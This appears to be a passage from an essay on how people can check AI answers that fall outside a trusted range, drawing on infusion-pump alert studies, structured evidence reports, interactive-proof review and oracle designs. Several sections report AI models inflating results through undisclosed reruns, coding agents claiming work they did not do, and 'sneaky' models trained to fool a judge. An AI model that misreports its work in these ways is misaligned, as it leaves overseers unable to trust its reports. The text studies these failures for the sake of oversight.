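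A high rate of false leads is tolerable when tests are cheap and reliable and a failed candidate harms nobody. Antibiotic researchers can be wrong five times out of six and still gain much more than they lose. An envelope that blocked unfamiliar molecules before the dish test would save them little and could make them miss a drug. The A-Lab reported a lower failure rate, but its test was poor at recognising failures.

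Hurricane forecasts differ because people have to act before they can check them, and the harm from an error is large. People can reasonably rely on a model they don't understand because each season brings many storms, the results arrive within days, and outsiders measure its accuracy. The model had earned a strong reputation after two seasons.

Few important questions yield evidence at that rate. If an AI system predicts that an alloy will last 30 years inside a reactor, nobody can confirm the prediction directly for 30 years, and by then the system's developers will have replaced it many times. Engineers can speed up the wear in a laboratory, but then they rely on a model of how accelerated wear relates to wear in the reactor. A record of accurate one-year predictions would help only if the alloy fails slowly and steadily, rather than through a process that starts in the twentieth year.

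## How should a system present an answer that falls outside the envelope?

When an answer falls outside the envelope, the system can block it, release it with a warning, or hold it until someone tests it. Hospitals have long experience with blocks and warnings, because the pumps that feed drugs into patients' veins use both.

### Blocks and warnings on hospital pumps

A smart infusion pump compares the dose a nurse enters with limits the hospital set for each drug. Above a hard limit, the pump won't run the infusion as entered. Above a soft limit, it shows a warning that the nurse can override. Some pumps also warn the nurse when they change the rate by a large percentage in one step.

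Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020:

| Type of alert | Alerts per 100 infusions with limits switched on | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | None, since nurses can't override it |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% |
| Large rate change | 20.3 | 97.8% |

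The researchers work for the pump maker Baxter. They credit hard limits with 68% of all "good catches", but they count every hard-limit stop as a good catch, even if the dose was right. Their data also don't show which overrides were mistakes.

Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, studied one intensive care unit for newborns. Over three years, hard limits stopped 160 attempts to exceed the maximum dose, some by a factor of more than 20. Of the 20 attempts the team reviewed, 15 were true discrepancies. The other five, a quarter of the sample, were probably false rejections caused by nurses running the pump fast to fill the tubing. Nurses overrode 79% of the warnings about high doses, but the warnings also led them to cancel or change 2,093 infusions.

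About 13% of infusions in this unit ran in a basic mode that bypasses the dose limits, partly because the hospital's list left out many fluids that nurses needed. An envelope that omits too many ordinary cases can therefore stop protecting people, because they bypass it.

A high override rate doesn't prove that nurses are careless. If one warning in 100 concerns a real error, a nurse who overrides every warning is right 99 times in 100 but lets every real error through. Warnings prevent errors only if the people who see them can tell which ones are serious.

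The number of warnings and how often they repeat also matter. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians who received about 1.3 million reminders through their health-record software. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. At that rate, three extra reminders would cut acceptance to about a third of its original level. Acceptance fell a further 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. However, acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months. These are correlations, but they suggest that people respond less because they get too many uninformative warnings, not because a warning is old.

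Hard limits work well for a dose 20 times the maximum, which is almost certainly a mistake. Unfamiliar answers from an AI system are different because they include some of the best ones. The table covers 1,000 answers like the unlikely one in the earlier example, of which 5% are right. A right answer gains 100 and a wrong one loses 1,000. The table assumes that people override 93% of warnings whether or not the answer is right, and that the test is the better of the two single tests considered earlier.

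| Treatment | Right answers used | Wrong answers used | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block them all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release them with a warning | 46.5 | 883.5 | −878,850 |
| Hold them for a test | 45 | 0.95 | +2,550 |

The comparison understates the value of warnings, because people who know the subject would do better than chance. Warnings suit answers that a reader can judge immediately. For other answers, holding is better if somebody runs the tests. A laboratory that receives 20 held answers a day and can test only five a day will have 450 waiting after a month, and most of them might as well have been blocked. People therefore need enough information about each answer to decide which to test.

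### A report in seven fields

The table below shows what such a report could contain. The molecule K-17 and all its figures are invented.

| Field | Invented entry for K-17 |
|---|---|
| Claim | K-17 stops a drug-resistant strain of *E. coli* from growing in a dish at 4 micrograms per millilitre |
| How it is outside the envelope | Its similarity to the nearest training molecule is 0.18, and the cutoff is 0.35. Its weight and solubility are within the usual ranges |
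| Evidence | Machine-checked: the structure is chemically valid. Tested: nothing yet. Only argued: K-17 blocks an enzyme that the bacteria need |
| Confidence | 8%, because 4 of 50 earlier candidates this unfamiliar worked |
| Cheapest decisive test | Make a small batch and try it in a dish, for $3,000 |
| Harm if wrong | From the test: $3,000 wasted. From treating patients: poisoning, or an infection left untreated |
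| Actions that should wait | Animal tests, until two separate batches pass in a dish and K-17 passes a toxicity test on human cells. Treating patients, until animal and safety trials succeed |

The claim is narrow so that a result can contradict it. "K-17 is a promising antibiotic" would survive almost any experiment.

The next field names the unusual property instead of giving a general novelty score, because different properties raise different doubts. Low similarity to the training data makes the predicted activity less reliable, while an unusually heavy molecule might raise doubts about whether the body could absorb it.

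The evidence field separates tests from arguments because a fluent account of how K-17 blocks an enzyme could make readers forget that nobody has made the molecule.

The confidence figure comes from a record of similar candidates. A figure of 8% is calibrated if about 8% of the answers given that figure turn out to be right. With only 50 earlier candidates, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 19%, so the system should report the counts as well as the percentage.

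A test is decisive if either result would change what people do next. Suppose the dish test passes 95% of compounds that work and 2% of those that don't. A pass would raise the chance that K-17 works from 8% to about 81%, and a failure would lower it to below 0.5%. A second, independent pass would raise it to 99.5%, which is why the report requires two batches. If the test instead passed 70% of compounds that don't work, one pass would raise the chance only to about 11%.

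The best test depends on the form of the claim. A cryptographer's blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), discusses two attacks that Anthropic's researchers found with an AI model. The first, against a weaker version of the digital signature scheme HAWK, finishes in a few hours, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The second only speeds up an attack on the cipher AES, and checking a result like that may require a formal proof and experts to read its formal statement.

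The last two fields vary by action, because it can be reasonable to test an answer long before it is reasonable to act on it. Every action that must wait needs a condition that ends the wait, because holding an answer indefinitely amounts to blocking it.

### Accepting a claim by checking parts of it

A reader may want to question the system before accepting a claim. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a way to do this without trusting the system's explanations. The method uses one AI system, whereas debate uses two. The human reviewer decides based only on checks that a false claim has a known chance of failing.

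The review works as follows:

1. The AI makes a claim, which stays fixed. If the AI revises it, a new review begins.
2. The reviewer chooses a check and asks the AI for the details it requires.
3. The reviewer carries out the check. If it fails, the reviewer rejects the claim.
4. If it passes, an evidence score, which starts at 1, increases.
5. The reviewer accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. For δ = 5%, the score must reach 20.
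6. If the reviewer runs out of rounds first, the claim is rejected by default.

Questions that only ask for clarification use up rounds without adding to the score. They can help the reviewer decide what to check next.

The size of each increase depends on two numbers. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the reviewer carries it out correctly, and c the lowest chance that the reviewer does so. In the worst case, every check that the reviewer gets wrong results in a pass. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

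r = 1 − c(1 − q),

and each pass multiplies the score by 1/r.

If the claim is false, the score is multiplied by 1/r with probability at most r and otherwise drops to zero, so its average never rises above 1. If the score reached 20 more than 5% of the time, its average would exceed 1. A reviewer who accepts a claim only when its score reaches 20 therefore accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time, even if the AI adapts its answers to everything the reviewer has asked.

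Suppose, for example, that an AI claims that multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers), A and B, gives C. The reviewer picks a random list x of zeros and ones, then calculates A × (B × x) and C × x. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so q is 0.5. This check takes much less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. In the paper's example, each pass nearly doubles the score, and the fifth raises it above 20. The reviewer then has at most a 3.3% chance of accepting a wrong product and at least a 91% chance of accepting a correct one. If the reviewer instead used the same total effort to multiply the matrices directly, a mistake in the long calculation could lead them to accept a wrong product 6.2% of the time. These figures assume particular levels of human reliability, which nobody has measured.

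The method works badly when an error shows up in only a few of the possible checks. Suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, which depends on 100 requirements. If only one requirement fails, a random check has a 1% chance of testing it. If the reviewer does 90% of checks correctly, the score reaches 20 only after 332 passed checks. Checking the whole list twice would take 200 checks and, with the same reviewer accuracy, would miss a conflict at most 1% of the time.

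More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the AI answers adequately 99% of the time and the reviewer is right 99% of the time, a true claim has at least a 90% chance of surviving five checks. For twenty checks, that minimum drops to 67%.

The guarantee depends on q and c being correct, and the method doesn't supply them. The value of c must hold even if the AI presents accurate details in a confusing way, so a reviewer's average success rate isn't enough. The claim must also be definitely true or false. No conversation can replace the dish test for K-17, because the AI doesn't have the missing evidence either.

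Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model questioned another. The questioning model could accept an answer at any point, so the guarantee didn't apply. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers unchanged, and 15% of its wrong ones. Acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 4.5. On a harder set, Haiku accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. A questioner that can't usefully check an answer may be judging only how good the argument sounds.

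### When the report misleads

A system can still fill in the seven fields misleadingly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that shows how. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a new way to train language models. It compared their results with a recent human-developed method that the models had never seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain once Epoch adjusted for its slower training and left out improvements from reruns. Fable's method didn't improve performance.

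Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. Even if a method is useless, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the typical run. Fable's own notes described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measurements, while Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A reader who checked every sentence could still have been misled by what the write-ups left out.

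Such omissions are common. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 coding agents to review collections of files, then compared their final reports with records of what the agents had done. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those runs it didn't tell the user. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with overstated reports as in runs where they opened every file.

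A separate program could therefore fill in the evidence field from the system's activity logs. The logs would record every training run and file opened, so the system couldn't hide reruns by leaving them out of its written answer. For K-17, the program should also report how many molecules the system scored before choosing this one, since the highest of a million scores should be discounted more than the highest of ten.

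Better checks of the finished text would help less with omissions. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested AI programs that look for mistakes in policy research. On papers with one error each, the share of errors found by the best program rose from about 30% to 99% in around eighteen months, though the 99% doesn't account for false alarms. But a checker that sees only the paper can't count runs that the paper doesn't mention.

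Developers can train models to write solutions that are easier to check, as Kirchner and colleagues (2024) did with school mathematics problems. They trained a small model to judge solutions, a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that the judge would accept, and a "sneaky" model to write wrong ones that it would accept. As Zhang and colleagues note, this training made solutions easier to check for people with little time. But people became worse at judging the sneaky model's solutions as training went on. Clear writing therefore helps readers if the model is trained to be correct, but the ability to write convincingly can also make wrong answers harder to catch.

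### Short answers that people can score

Another response is to leave the system little room for persuasion. *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, 2017) proposes two such designs for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions.

In their low-bandwidth design, the oracle picks from a short list that people have written, and its reward depends on how well its choice performs. If it picks one molecule out of 1,024, it sends only 10 bits, far too little for a persuasive essay. The list is an output envelope too, since the oracle can't propose a molecule that isn't on it. It can still make surprising discoveries if the list is long and people don't know which entries are good. But a longer list gives the oracle more influence, and people must still test its choice, because a listed molecule might be toxic.

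In the counterfactual design, the oracle receives a reward only when nobody reads its answer. For example, a machine could seal one in every 100 predictions at random, and the laboratory could run the test anyway. The oracle's reward would depend on how close the sealed prediction was to the result. People could read the other 99 predictions, but the oracle would get no reward for them. It would gain nothing from influencing its readers, because nobody reads the answers that earn rewards. The design works only for questions that people can settle without using the answer, so it suits predictions better than inventions.

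The confidence field can use the same idea. Suppose a system states a probability x, and its penalty is (x − 1)² if the answer turns out to be right and x² if it is wrong. If the true chance is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²,

which is lowest when x = p. For a molecule with an 8% chance of working, an honest 8% has an average penalty of 0.07, while an exaggerated 50% has a penalty of 0.25. People would also have to test a random sample of the low-confidence answers. Otherwise the system would seldom receive a score for being too pessimistic.

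These methods work for the claim and the confidence figure, but a long proof or a new theory doesn't fit into 10 bits. Answers like these still need a proof checker or an experiment.

### A claim whose method must stay secret

Publishing the evidence would sometimes cause harm. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) openly described attacks on HAWK and on a reduced version of AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. In December the company handled a more dangerous finding differently.

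On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and were not present in the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

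The companies are withholding their methods, the names of the affected algorithms, and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings and are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

US agencies had already referred to the discoveries on 2 December, but their notices seemed to differ about the danger. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), three federal bodies said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency, in a notice it issued alone that day, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The two can be consistent if an attack is hard to carry out now but would do great damage later.

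The Record reported in December that the US had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. This is good evidence that the weaknesses are real, since the agency has its own experts and false warnings would damage its credibility. Two competing companies were also involved, which adds some support, although the joint statement doesn't make clear whether they found the same weakness. Outsiders have much less basis for judging how serious the weaknesses are.

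The companies might be able to demonstrate the discovery publicly without revealing the method. If one of them can forge digital signatures, an outside cryptographer could create a new key and challenge the company to sign a message with it, which would be practically impossible to do by luck. However, the demonstration would reveal which algorithm was weak, and that might help attackers find the weakness. It also wouldn't work if the discovery makes an attack faster but still too slow to carry out. Experts would then have to read the argument in confidence.

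People can decide whether to act without seeing the method. The companies and the US government recommend moving to the post-quantum standards sooner, and both companies plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027. Suppose an organisation that hurries loses 1 unit if the warning is exaggerated and gains 49 units if it is right. By the acceptance rule, hurrying makes sense if the warning has more than a 2% chance of being right. But because the algorithms' names are secret, organisations can't tell which of their systems to replace first.
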